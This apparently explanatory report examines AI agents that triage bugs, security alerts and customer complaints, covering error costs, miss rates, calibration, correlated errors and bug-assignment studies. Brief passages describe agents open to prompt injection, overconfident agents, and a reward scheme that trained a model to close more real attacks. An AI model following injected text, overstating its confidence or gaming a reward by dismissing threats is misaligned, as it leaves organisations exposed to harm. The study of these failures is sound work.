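# AI agents that triage bugs, security incidents and customer reports: failures, accountability and oversight

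## How triage works and what an agent takes over

Triage means sorting incoming problems when people cannot deal with all of them at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, "to sort", and in medicine it came to mean dividing the casualties of a battle or disaster into immediate, urgent and non-urgent cases. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 234 papers on software triage, where the scarce resource is engineers' time.

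In software and security work, triaging an item means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is, who should handle it and how soon. An item can be a bug report, a security alert, a vulnerability report or a customer complaint. Most items are minor, mistaken or already known, but a few are critical, meaning they will cause serious harm if nobody acts on them in time.

A triage agent gathers evidence about an item and then recommends or makes a triage decision. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to read and write text. Following one item through each of the four queues as people run them shows what the agent takes over.

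### Four queues

Suppose Firefox crashes and a user loses a half-completed form. The user reports this in Bugzilla, Mozilla's shared bug database. Each component, or part of the product, has a named triage owner. Some bugs arrive under a general heading instead of a specific component, so a statistical classifier estimates which component fits best and moves the bug there if its confidence passes a threshold. Under Mozilla's *Triage for Bugzilla*, the owner goes through new bugs at least once a week and gives each defect a severity. Mozilla's *Defect Severity* puts crashes with data loss in the top class, S1. If the owner cannot reproduce the crash, they ask the user for details and may close the bug as incomplete if the user doesn't reply.

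Security alerts come from detection rules that run over an organisation's logs, rather than from people. They go to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and investigates alerts. For example, a rule might flag a run of faulty requests from one address that a web server has rejected. An attacker probing for hidden pages can produce that pattern, but so can a badly written script that belongs to the company's own staff. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage in which an analyst either closes the alert or escalates it to people with more authority or expertise. A closed alert may get no further review. Many alerts are "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity is legitimate in that particular company, and only a check of the local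 context can establish this.

Vulnerability reports come from outside researchers, often through a platform such as HackerOne, where companies invite strangers to look for security flaws and pay for valid findings. HackerOne's *Report States* describes the process. A report starts as "new". If HackerOne's staff can validate it, it waits for the customer's own team to confirm the finding and its severity. It then becomes "triaged", meaning the company should treat the flaw as live. Otherwise it may be closed as a duplicate, informative (true but needing no action), not applicable or spam, and the researcher loses reputation points for the last two. A report that has waited more than 30 days for further information closes automatically as informative.

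The software company GitLab is one such customer. In GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the security team reviews HackerOne's validation, closes duplicates, and computes a score under CVSS, a standard formula for rating vulnerabilities. It then imports the report into GitLab's issue tracker with labels and a due date. The vulnerability is then also a bug in an engineering queue, where a second round of sorting can go wrong.

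Customer complaints are triaged in a similar way. *Past, Present, and Future of Bug Tracking in the Generative AI Era* (Torun, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional workflow. Suppose a customer writes that the login page freezes after she presses "submit". Customer support tries to reproduce the fault, asking her for more details until it succeeds. Support then classifies the problem and checks whether it is a defect. If the cause is a wrong setting or a missing permission, support resolves it without changing the code. If it is a defect, a project manager or team lead decides whether to fix it and assigns a developer. The customer is told if the defect will not be fixed. After a change of settings or a repair to the code, she has to confirm that the problem is gone. If she says that a repair has not worked, the complaint goes back for further handling.

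### The decisions common to all four

The queues use different terms, but triage in each means deciding whether an item is real, whether it is new, how bad it is, how soon someone should work on it, and who that should be. The triager then closes the item, leaves it waiting or escalates it. The order of these decisions varies. Zhao and colleagues put the duplicate check first, while Torun and colleagues allow it at any stage. First-stage SOC work combines nearly all of these decisions into one choice between closing and escalating.

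Severity is how much harm an item can do, and priority is how soon somebody will work on it. Mozilla records them in separate fields. Its *Priority Definitions* range from P1 (fix in the current release cycle) through P3 (backlog) to P5 (Mozilla will not fix it but would accept a fix from someone else). In Mozilla's *Bug Triage*, a guide for the team that builds the releases, severity is an input to priority, so an error in severity is likely to carry over into priority. Two equally severe crashes can still get different priorities, because a crash that Mozilla is tracking for the public release automatically becomes P1, while one it is tracking for the nightly test build becomes P2. Neither field is an exact measurement, and Torun and colleagues list subjectivity among the standing problems of triage because team members assign different severities to the same symptoms.

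Closure ends the handling of an item, and people may never look at it again. The triage owner would close the Firefox crash by marking it as incomplete. Deprioritisation leaves the item open but ranks it so low that people handle it late or never, as would happen if the owner gave the crash P3 and it sat in the backlog for two years. Mozilla also has an in-between state, marked by the keyword "stalled", which keeps a bug open but takes it off the list of bugs awaiting triage.

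A misrouted item stays open, perhaps even with the right severity, but it sits with a team that cannot or will not resolve it, as when a fault in the graphics code goes to the networking team. Engineers call it "bug tossing" when a report passes from team to team until it reaches a suitable one. At Mozilla, a triager who finds a minor bug in the wrong component moves it or asks the other component's owner, but for an S1 or S2 bug the triager must also notify the release managers. This is a sensible precaution, but it only helps if somebody has already given the bug the right severity.

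A miss is a critical item that a person or system closed or left too low in the queue, and the miss rate is the share of critical items that were missed. A false escalation is a harmless item passed to a person as if it might be serious. The base rate is the share of all incoming items that are critical, and it is usually low. If 10 items in a queue of 1,000 are critical, the base rate is 1 per cent. An agent that wrongly closes three of those 10 and handles everything else correctly is right on 99.7 per cent of items but has a miss rate of 30 per cent.

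### Why organisations hand the work over

Organisations use agents for triage because of the volume. Tsegai and colleagues report that a large SOC receives tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction turn out to be real compromises. The number of vulnerability reports jumped in 2026, because researchers, and people who were not really researchers, began to produce them with AI tools. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), written by HackerOne's head of operations, dates the change to February. According to the company's own figures, the third quarter was its busiest on record, 130 per cent above the same quarter a year earlier. HackerOne hired more staff and let agents close the clear-cut reports.

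Some of the extra reports are good, so an organisation cannot simply demand more of every reporter. Because it also has too few people to read every report, automating the first read is an obvious thing to try.

### What a triage agent does

GitHub Next's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) includes the full text of a short agent that sorts new issues in a software project on GitHub, the code-hosting service. The agent starts whenever somebody opens or reopens an issue. Its instructions are to find issues without labels, read the title and body of each, research the issue in the project's code, and add one of seven permitted labels, such as "bug", "question" or "documentation". It then writes a comment to the person who filed the issue, explaining the label and outlining how the project might address the problem. None of the labels expresses severity, so the agent can label the loss of a user's data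 as a bug but not as urgent. GitHub (2026) opened the underlying technology to a public preview in June.

Security agents investigate further. CORTEX, a research system, divides the job among several cooperating agents. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) tested it on alerts from working security operations centres (SOCs). An alert might show, for example, that one account logged in from two cities more than 500 miles apart, too close together in time for the person to have travelled between them.

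1. One agent reads the alert and chooses the matching line of investigation, here "geographic impossibility".
2. A second agent queries the company's systems through tools, which are small programs that the model can call by name. One tool searches raw logs and another retrieves summaries of past behaviour; others fetch the record of a user or a machine.
3. A third agent weighs the results and writes a report with a verdict, a short rationale tied to the evidence, and the addresses and accounts involved.
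4. A last tool can write the new status into the incident record.

The system took about two and a half minutes per alert (the median) and made 3.1 tool calls on average.

CORTEX classifies each alert as "actionable" or "non-actionable". The non-actionable class has four subclasses: suspicious but expected behaviour, a flawed detection rule, bad data, and "undetermined", which means insufficient evidence. If any line of investigation calls for escalation, the whole alert becomes actionable, which is a cautious policy. But alerts that the system could not work out are classed as non-actionable along with the harmless ones, and whether a person ever sees them depends on what the organisation does with the "undetermined" subclass.

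These agents run in a loop. The model receives the text of the item and a description of each tool. It writes a query, and ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the text. The model repeats this until it gives a decision or reaches a limit. In experiments by Tsegai and colleagues, the simplest design could make up to three tool calls per alert, while a design called ReAct, in which each result guides the next query, could make up to five.

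Older automation lacks this loop. A fixed rule, such as HackerOne's thirty-day limit, depends on one or two recorded facts, gives the same answer every time, and makes the reason clear. Text classifiers came next. Torun and colleagues recount that early researchers treated assigning bugs as sorting documents. Their programs turned each report into a list of word weights, commonly using TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's frequency in the report by a measure of its rarity across all reports. The name of an obscure graphics driver therefore counts for far more than the word "crash". The program learned which weights went with which developer from past reports and the people who had resolved them.

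A classifier of that kind works only from the report it receives, and reports often give little detail. Torun and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 78.1 per cent of reports at Mozilla and Eclipse, another large software project, had fewer than 100 words. Some security tools do bring in surrounding events, but Tsegai and colleagues point out that these tools follow a set procedure and do not choose what else to look up when the evidence falls short. An agent can make that choice, for example by searching the logs for the browser version when a complaint omits it.

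The agent also decides when to stop investigating, and it can write a fluent, confident explanation after a thin investigation. A written rationale lets an analyst inspect the decision and override it, which is one of the main arguments for using language models for triage. The same rationale may encourage over-reliance, the habit of accepting a system's recommendation without checking it enough to catch its errors. Because the agent reads whatever strangers send in, it is also open to prompt injection, in which it follows text in that material as if it were an instruction.

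### How much authority the agent holds

Agents with the same model and tools can have very different powers over an item. The table lists these powers roughly in order of how much each removes an item from human view.

| Authority | What the agent may do | Who still looks at the item |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | Add a summary, question or recommendation | Everyone who would have looked before |
| Label | Set the type, component or severity | The same people, but lists sorted by label now show it higher or lower |
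| Route | Assign it to a team or person | The receiving team |
| Defer | Lower its priority or mark it as waiting | Somebody, if the queue ever gets that far |
| Close | End its handling | Nobody, unless someone reopens it |
| Act on systems | Merge code, lock an account, disconnect a machine | Depends on whether the agent also closes the item |

When an agent closes an item and no person has decided on that item, this is automatic closure.

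GitHub lets a project's owner grant most of these powers separately. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a design in which the agent can only read. The agent requests an action in a fixed format, and a separate job with the necessary permission carries it out if the owner has allowed that kind of action. The owner can also limit the number and targets of actions, for example by allowing only one closure per run (the default) and only for issues with a certain label. GitHub's *Example*, a guide for maintainers, lists possible grants ranging from labelling and commenting through assigning and closing to merging code, and the software blocks anything the owner has not listed.

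This kind of authority is different from autonomy, which is how freely a system works, though the two are easy to confuse. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal et al., 2026) grades autonomy from level 0, where a system gives one fixed response to one request, to level 4, where it plans, acts and learns continuously, and rates the security risk as rising with the level. For triage, a system's permissions matter at least as much, because a crude script that can close reports can hide far more of them than a sophisticated agent that can only comment.

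A triage agent can do damage even if it cannot change the production systems that serve customers, because a triage queue mostly directs people's attention. GitHub's guide partly reflects this. It puts closing issues in the same class as changing code, and advises owners to let agents that can do either act only on content from trusted contributors.

A wrong label can be enough to leave a bug unfixed. If an agent marks the Firefox crash S3 instead of S1, and the bug goes to the backlog as P3, the record stays open and people keep losing work to the crash. If a bug of that rank affected one version and is still open at the next, Mozilla assumes by default that it won't fix the bug in the next version either, so nobody has to make a further decision.

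## The kinds of triage error and what each costs

A triage agent can close a critical item, rank it too low, send it to the wrong team, or merge it with another item that only looks like the same problem. It can also escalate something harmless. These errors differ most in who can notice them and when.

| Error | What happens to the item | Who can notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful closure | Handling ends | The reporter, if there is one; otherwise whoever suffers the harm | Within days if the reporter objects; otherwise after the harm, or never |
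| Too low a priority | It stays open behind less serious work | Whoever next goes through the backlog | Often weeks or months later |
| Misrouting | It waits with a team that cannot or will not resolve it | The receiving team | When that team reads it |
| Wrongful merging | It closes as a duplicate of a different problem | The reporter | When a repair of the other problem doesn't help |
| False escalation | A person reviews a harmless item | The reviewer | At the review |

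Analysts complain about false escalations that waste their afternoon, but not about alerts they never saw. An organisation that adjusts its agent in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it close more alerts.

A bug report or a customer complaint at least has a reporter who may object. The maintainers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, closed 1,459 issues in a mass review and gave people 14 days to ask for an issue to be reopened. People made these decisions, not an agent. By 4 September only three issues had come back, which Next.js' *how we closed 1500 github issues* (2026) treats as a sign that most of the decisions were right. That may be so, but the count only includes issues where someone saw the notice, still cared and replied, so it is closer to a minimum number of wrong closures than to an estimate.

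Security alerts usually have no reporter, so the first sign of a wrongful closure may be the damage. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* summarises the intrusions that its incident-response firm, Mandiant, investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, an outside body told them in 34 per cent, and the attacker told them in 14 per cent. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, or 122 days in espionage cases. These figures show how late victims can learn of an intrusion, but they don't measure how often triage was to blame, because they include intrusions that never raised an alert.

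Wrongful merging is harder to spot than plain closure because the closed item links to a live one, which makes the closure look justified. If two Firefox crashes with the same error message but different causes are merged, engineers may fix one while the second user's browser keeps crashing and losing her forms. How likely she is to catch the mistake depends on when the system consults her. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) describes a feature that shows a reporter up to three possible matches while she is still writing the report and leaves the choice to her. The agent instructions for OrcaSlicer, a 3D printing program, tell the agent to post suspected duplicates after the report is submitted and announce that the issue will close in three days unless someone comments or votes against it, so a reporter who is away for a week may miss the chance to object.

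Some duplicates are deliberate. The maintainers' guide for typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool, warns that users occasionally refile an issue because they think the original should have stayed open, and it tells maintainers to read the original. An agent that only compares the two texts would close the second report too, and so dismiss the best available evidence that closing the first was a mistake.

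Misrouting an item or setting its priority too low is easier to repair because the item stays open. But if an agent sets both the team and the priority, it can get both wrong before anyone has read the item. Since June, GitHub has let agents fill in the area and priority of an issue as they create it.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose 10,000 items arrive and 20 of them are critical. An agent that misses 8 of the 20 and wrongly escalates 92 harmless items is 99 per cent accurate, but its miss rate is 40 per cent. A script that closes everything is 99.8 per cent accurate and misses all 20 critical items.

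Good human analysts can have lower accuracy than either. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that investigate security incidents, gives a baseline for experienced analysts: they detect about 85 to 90 per cent of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. On the same 10,000 items, those rates would produce two or three misses and between 2,000 and 3,000 false escalations, so accuracy would be 70 to 80 per cent. The analysts would find far more of the critical items than the agent does, yet score twenty or thirty points lower. *SIR-Bench* avoids this problem by weighting detection more heavily than the dismissal of false alarms, on the grounds that a missed attacker keeps their access while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time.

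The base rate also affects what share of escalations are worth reading. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) calculates this for a system that looks for malware in snapshots of computer memory. The system flagged 44 per cent of the snapshots labelled as malware and 31 per cent of the harmless ones. In the test set, where 61 per cent of snapshots were malware, 69 per cent of its flags were correct. If malware made up 1 per cent of snapshots, only 1.4 per cent of its flags would be correct, or about 70 false alarms for each real find. The test used only 41 snapshots, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

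Organisations often don't know their own base rate well. Wei and colleagues cite research that puts false positives at close to 99 per cent of SOC alerts, and industry reports that put them at 40 to 45 per cent. An agent tested at one of these rates could perform very differently at the other.

### When closing an item is worth the risk

Let *p* be the probability that an item is critical, given everything the agent has found out about it. If the agent closes the item, the expected loss is *p* × (cost of a miss). If it passes the item to a person, the organisation pays for one review. So the agent should close the item only if

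*p* × (cost of a miss) < (cost of a review),

which means that *p* must be below (cost of a review) ÷ (cost of a miss). With a review at $50 and a miss at $500,000, the limit is 1 in 10,000. The calculation supposes that the reviewer would recognise the critical item. If reviewers catch only 85 per cent of them, a review is worth less and the limit loosens slightly, to 1 in 8,500.

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use a slightly different formula, (cost of a false alarm) ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss), because they count the cost of a review only when the item proves harmless. At these prices, the two formulas give practically the same answer.

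The limit is strict. In the example above, 1 item in 500 is critical before review, so the agent needs evidence that lowers the odds about twentyfold before it can close an item. The agent with 99 per cent accuracy closed 9,896 items, including 8 critical ones, or about 1 in 1,240. Those misses cost $4 million, while having people review all the closed items would have cost about $495,000.

Developers can give an agent a much looser limit for closing alerts without stating it, through the rewards they use in training. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used numerical rewards to train a small language model to triage alerts in a simulated company network. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a false alarm. If *p* is the probability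 that an alert is an attack, closing scores 1 − 2*p* on average and reviewing scores 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. At $50 a review, that policy would be sensible if a missed attack cost $125.

In all six training runs, the rewarded model closed more attacks of unfamiliar types than before. Canale suspects the incentive caused this but could not test it directly. A fivefold penalty for closing an attack gave mixed results, and by the same arithmetic it only moves the break-even point to about 15 per cent.

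Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the effect of the escalation threshold on a standard set of network-traffic records, without real analysts, and counted a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. One of their classifiers missed 32,490 attacks when it escalated only alerts with a raw score of at least 0.7. After they corrected its scores and lowered the threshold to 0.09, it missed 2,286, while false escalations rose from 9,285 to 20,396. They changed the scores and the threshold together, so much of the improvement may come from escalating more alerts.

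### Whether an agent's confidence can support the rule

The rule needs a value for *p*, and the obvious source is the agent's stated confidence. This works only if the agent is well calibrated, meaning that about 90 per cent of the items it calls harmless with 90 per cent confidence really are harmless.

The evidence so far is discouraging and suggests that agents are overconfident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents judge whether software repairs by the same underlying model would work, on 100 difficult tasks. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted an average success rate of 73 per cent, but the true rate was 35 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro agents predicted 77 per cent against a true rate of 22 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 agents predicted 61 per cent against 27 per cent. Newer models have since come out, and judging code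 repairs is not triage, but both tasks require an agent to decide from evidence whether there is a problem.

Some features of triage could make the problem worse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest ones. A critical item that looks harmless is a hard question. Triage agents also depend on tools for gathering evidence, and *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that such tools, including web search, systematically made agents overconfident.

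Consistent overconfidence is easy to correct. If repairs that an agent rated 90 per cent likely to work have in the past worked 60 per cent of the time, a rating of 90 can be treated as 60. Kaddour and colleagues made this kind of correction for the GPT agents and removed nearly all of the average error. But the correction doesn't change how the scores rank the repairs, and the ranking was poor. Given one repair that worked and one that failed, the agents scored the working one higher between 51 and 58 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Asking an agent to look for bugs before it gave its estimate improved the ranking somewhat for two of the three models, though the sample was too small to be sure.

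*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), however, concludes that agents' confidence scores are useful for ranking items, though they should not be read as probabilities without correction. Ranking requires the scores to vary, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models' scores tend to cluster. In an extreme case, every model that Canale fine-tuned gave a confidence of 0.9 on every alert, because all the training examples had contained that number. A safeguard that let the model close an alert only at 0.9 or above therefore could not block any closures.

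*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents by rewarding confidence that matched how their tasks eventually turned out, and the confidence scores became a usable early warning of failure. The agents learned which tasks they were likely to fail, but not which of several attempts at the same task would fail. The main results come from small models in text-based environments. Similar training might produce a triage agent that reports low confidence on the types of alert it handles badly. But the agent would need to learn from outcomes, and when an item is wrongly closed, there is often no later outcome to reveal the mistake.

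Even a much better agent would struggle to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. If an agent answers in whole percentage points and is 99 per cent sure an item is harmless, that still leaves a 1 in 100 chance that the item is critical, which is a hundred times the limit. To be 95 per cent confident that a class of closures meets the limit, an organisation would have to check about 30,000 of them and find no critical item. Stated confidence may help to decide what people read first, but it can't currently justify closing an item when a miss would do that much harm.

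### Why escalating everything also causes misses

At the prices used here, having people read all 10,000 items is the cheapest policy, costing $500,000. But people may not be able to read that many. If they fall behind, a critical item sits unread while the harm continues, with much the same effect as if the agent had closed it.

A standard formula from queueing theory shows how quickly this happens:

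mean time in system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate).

"Time in system" covers both the wait and the review. If a team can review 100 items a day and receives 90, each item spends an average of 1 ÷ (100 − 90) = 0.1 day in the system. If the team receives 99, which is ten per cent more, the average is ten times as long, a full day. At 100 arrivals a day the average keeps rising, and at 110 the backlog grows by ten items every day.

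The formula holds for a simple queue in which items arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. Review times are also random and follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. The team works like a single reviewer who takes items in order of arrival, never abandons one, and on average can review them faster than they arrive.

Real queues don't meet most of these conditions. Alerts come in bursts, because one attack or faulty update can trigger hundreds, and bursts make the waits longer. In Canale's simulation, daily peaks overwhelmed the automatic detectors long before the average load did. Reviewers can take the most serious items first, which protects a critical item from the delay if the agent has ranked it correctly. The exact figures are therefore only a guide, but waits rise steeply in almost any queue as it approaches capacity.

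In a quiet week, a false escalation costs $50 of a reviewer's time. When the team is almost at capacity, it also delays every item behind it, and one of those may be critical. The limit on *p* in the closing rule should therefore rise with the load. Canale gives some idea of the effect. When the simulated network grew tenfold and the analysts could still tolerate only ten false alarms a day, the share of attacks that one detection system found without exceeding that number fell from 62 to 32 per cent.

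The same formula suggests that an agent may need to close only a few items. If 100 items a day reach a team that can review 100, closing the ten most obviously harmless ones cuts the average time to a tenth of a day. But a large SOC with tens of thousands of alerts a day has to leave nearly all of them without human review, so it will have to accept some misses however it sets up the agent, unless it can change its detection rules to produce fewer alerts.

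### One agent repeats its mistakes

Suppose a triager has a 40 per cent chance of missing each of the 20 critical items. If the misses are independent, it will usually miss between 4 and 12 of them, and the chance of missing all 20 is about 1 in 91 million. Now suppose the items share a feature that causes the triager to miss either all of them or none, with a 40 per cent chance of missing all 20. It still misses 8 on average, so the average miss rate doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

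Analysts on a team make partly independent errors. They share training and written procedures, but their experience and habits differ, so an alert that fools one of them may not fool the next. An agent is more likely to repeat an error because it applies the same model and instructions to every item. If it treats an empty search result as proof that an alert is harmless, it will do so on thousands of alerts.

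Running the agent again may not help either. When Canale repeated a triage run with the model's randomness set to zero, its verdict on each of the 169 alerts stayed the same, although another model in the same work varied between runs. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten agents running on one model with 50 forecasting questions, and calculated that together they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

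Switching to a second company's model helps less than expected, because models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, possibly because the companies train on much of the same text.

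The nearest evidence from triage is more mixed. Tsegai and colleagues tested five agent designs, all using the same model, on 225 alerts from real attack activity, and all five missed the same 26. If the designs had missed alerts independently at the same rates, all five would have missed about nine. A majority vote over three runs of one design missed 31 more alerts than the simplest design did in one run. But at least one design caught each of the other 199 alerts, so changing how an agent investigates can provide some of the variety that a team of people has.

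The problem grows when many organisations buy the same agent, because an attack that one customer's agent closes as harmless will probably get past the others too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts a 2021 result by the computer scientists Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still give worse results overall than noisier, independent judges.

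Repeated mistakes are at least easier to trace. When an analyst wrongly closes an alert at the end of a long shift, there is little to show which other alerts she got wrong. But if an agent wrongly closes one because a search came back empty, the organisation can find and reopen every other alert the agent closed after an empty search, provided that it kept the records and somebody found the first mistake.

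## Software bugs sent to the wrong team or ranked too low

Researchers have been trying to automate bug triage for about twenty years, helped by large open-source projects that publish their old tickets. Zhao and colleagues cite about 91 new reports a day for Eclipse and 300 for Mozilla. Most of the work covers bug assignment, which means choosing the developer or team that should fix a bug, and severity prediction, which means estimating how much harm the bug can do. Programs for both tasks learn from how people handled earlier bugs, including the ones they handled badly.

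### Learning from old tickets

Developers train an assignment program on closed tickets. Each ticket contains a text, usually the title and description, and the developer or team recorded as fixing the bug. For a new report, the program scores and ranks every possible owner. Early programs based the scores only on the words in the tickets. Later ones also used the files each developer had changed, who had worked with whom, and past handoffs. If the networking team has usually passed a certain kind of crash to the graphics team, a program that uses past handoffs can send the next one straight to graphics.

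Severity prediction works in much the same way, except that the program treats the severity someone gave each old ticket as the correct answer. Some programs find the most similar past reports and use their ratings. Others also measure the emotional tone of the wording, so a calm report of lost work could be rated less severe than an angry report about a misplaced button.

A language model can assign a bug or rank its priority by writing its answer as text, but it may name somebody who doesn't exist. Developers prevent this by giving the model a list of valid names and discarding any other answer. The person it names may still be the wrong choice, or may have left the project.

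Researchers usually report two measures of how accurately a program assigns bugs. Top-1 accuracy is the share of bugs for which the program's first choice is the recorded owner. Top-k accuracy is the share for which the recorded owner is among the first *k* names, so top-10 accuracy is never lower than top-1 and is often much higher. Top-10 is a fair measure of a tool that shows a triager ten names to choose from, but only top-1 matters if an agent sends the bug to one team and nobody checks the choice.

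Top-1 accuracy also gives a rough estimate of the delay. If every attempt has the same chance *a* of finding the right team, a bug goes to 1/*a* − 1 wrong teams on average. At 80 per cent accuracy, that is one wrong team for every four bugs. At 16 per cent, it is more than five for each bug, and if each team takes three days to return it, the average delay is over two weeks. In practice, a team that returns a bug often explains why, so later attempts should be more accurate than the first.

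### What recent tests found

In *Automated Bug Triaging using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*, Kiashemshaki, Khosravani and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on bug reports paired with their assignees. They used about 20,000 reports from Eclipse's Java tools and 120,000 from Mozilla, left out developers with fewer than ten fixes, and limited the model's answers to a list of valid names. They compared it with NCGBT, an earlier program that learns from a network linking bugs and developers.

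| Test data | Program | Top-1 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse, 2007–2015 | Language model | 15.6% | 47.5% |
| Eclipse, 2007–2015 | NCGBT | 23.1% | 67.5% |
| Mozilla, 1999–2021 | Language model | 1.3% | 75.3% |
| Mozilla, 1999–2021 | NCGBT | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Eclipse, January–June 2025 | Language model | 83.0% | 99.0% |
| Mozilla, January–June 2025 | Language model | 61.5% | 72.0% |

On the older Mozilla data, the language model produces the better shortlist, but if it had routed bugs on its own, it would have sent 987 in every 1,000 to the wrong person. Its top-2 accuracy is 74.3 per cent, so when the right name was on the list, it was nearly always in second place. Kiashemshaki and colleagues blame rarely seen developers and plausible candidates in the wrong order, but those causes would normally spread the right names over places two to ten. The jump in accuracy from the first name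 to the top two looks more like a fault in how the system fills first place.

The training was also short, at 500 steps of eight reports. That is 4,000 reports, about a twentieth of what was available for Mozilla, and longer training might improve the scores. On the other hand, the older data was split at random, so the model could learn from tickets filed after the one it had to assign, which a router in actual use can't do.

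The 2025 results are much better, probably because the model had to choose among the few developers who were active at the time. Choosing this way is closer to what a real project needs, though each test used only 200 bugs.

In *TianoForge*, Siavash, Boult and Moin (2026) automated four triage decisions in sequence: whether a bug is valid, whether it is a duplicate, what priority it should have and who should own it. They tested ten commercial models on EDK II, an open-source project for the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads. GPT-5.5 chose the person recorded as the bug's first assignee 97.3 per cent of the time.

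One model got 36 of the 37 bugs right, and the other nine got between 29 and 33. For each bug, the prompt contained the other 36 with their answers, along with hand-written rules, such as which developer takes a certain kind of build error in the cryptography package. Because there were so few bugs and the rules were written for the same project, the score is weak evidence of how the system would handle a bug that didn't fit the usual patterns.

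The models did less well on the other decisions. The best one set the right priority for 67.1 per cent of 75 bugs, while labelling every bug "medium" would have scored 43 per cent. The combined script, which ran on the 37 bugs with a known assignee, scored 55.9 per cent. Four of the 75 reports were invalid, and the best set-up found one of them. The combined script also marked about one of the 37 valid bugs as invalid, and might have closed that bug's report if it had been able to.

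Siavash and colleagues report that the script cut average triage time from about 11 days to 7 minutes, but these figures measure different things. Bugs waited an average of about 11 days for their first assignee, and presumably nobody was looking at them for nearly all of that time. The script took 7 minutes to process the whole batch. The comparison also leaves out the time people would spend correcting wrong priorities and assignments.

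### What companies learned by using it

The telecoms company Ericsson has one of the longest records of automated assignment. Its tool, Trouble Report Routing, grew from a research prototype into an internal product, which a team in Hungary has maintained since 2017. *Adopting Automated Bug Assignment in Practice* (2022) aims to study the tool's accuracy, its value to the company and its effect on working habits. According to Zhao and colleagues, the design assigns reports to software modules instead of individuals, and uses the program's confidence to decide when to involve people. Modules change hands less often than people change jobs, so the tool's historical data should go out of date more slowly.

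Microsoft's work concerns incidents, which are faults in live services. Across 20 of its large online services, engineers had to reassign between 4 and 92 per cent of incidents, depending on the service. Gao, Yaseen and colleagues (2020) found in *Scouts* that misrouting can make diagnosis take ten times as long. The right team is often hard to identify because an application in a data centre may depend on a host server, remote storage, and both virtual and physical networks. If the application slows down, any of the teams that run these systems could be responsible.

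*DeepTriage* (2020) describes a system that has recommended to engineers on Microsoft's Azure cloud service which team should handle an incident since 2017. Its developers planned an extension that would transfer an incident automatically when the system was confident that another team was responsible. They concluded that the system's top-ranked recommendations had to improve first, because no engineer would be there to correct a wrong choice.

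The second approach gives a team its own classifier, called a Scout, which only decides whether an incident belongs to that team. It can therefore use the team's own monitoring data, which would be hard to combine with every other team's data in one central program. Gao and colleagues report that the Scout for the physical network, working alone, shortened the time to mitigation for 65 per cent of the misrouted incidents in their data. This figure doesn't measure how much faster those incidents were mitigated.

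Zhao and colleagues describe Triangle, a later system that uses several language-model agents. One agent extracts the key phrases from an incident, another proposes five teams, and a third searches the monitoring logs for more evidence. The candidate teams' agents then vote. If more than half agree on a team, that team gets the incident; otherwise the system tries again with the new evidence, for up to five rounds. This clearly improves on a program that reads the text once and picks a team, but somebody still has to take the incident if the agents never reach a majority.

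Despite this progress, Zhao and colleagues find a persistent gap between research prototypes and systems that companies can deploy. Nearly all incident data is confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the tests, and many academic studies rely on small, incomplete or simulated data. Researchers also lack standard tasks and measures. They often treat assignment as text matching, although a real triager has to consider who is available, which bugs block others, and the consequences of a wrong transfer.

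### How a data-loss bug gets buried

Suppose a user of a note-taking program reports that the last lines of her note disappear when she narrows the window. She adds that the screen probably isn't refreshing. In fact the program has deleted the lines and autosaved the shortened note. The bug destroys people's work, but she has described it as a display glitch. An agent that could run the program might discover the loss by narrowing the window and reopening the file, but one that only reads reports has to rely on her description.

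The first danger is that the agent has learned from old labels that were wrong. Past triagers gave most reports about screen refreshing a low severity, and they were usually right. But a few of those bugs destroyed data, and if nobody corrected their labels, the agent learns to treat them as minor too. The test data may contain the same wrong labels, in which case repeating the mistake counts as a correct answer. Records of who fixed a bug can also name the wrong person, because a contributor without permission to change the code needs a colleague to submit the fix.

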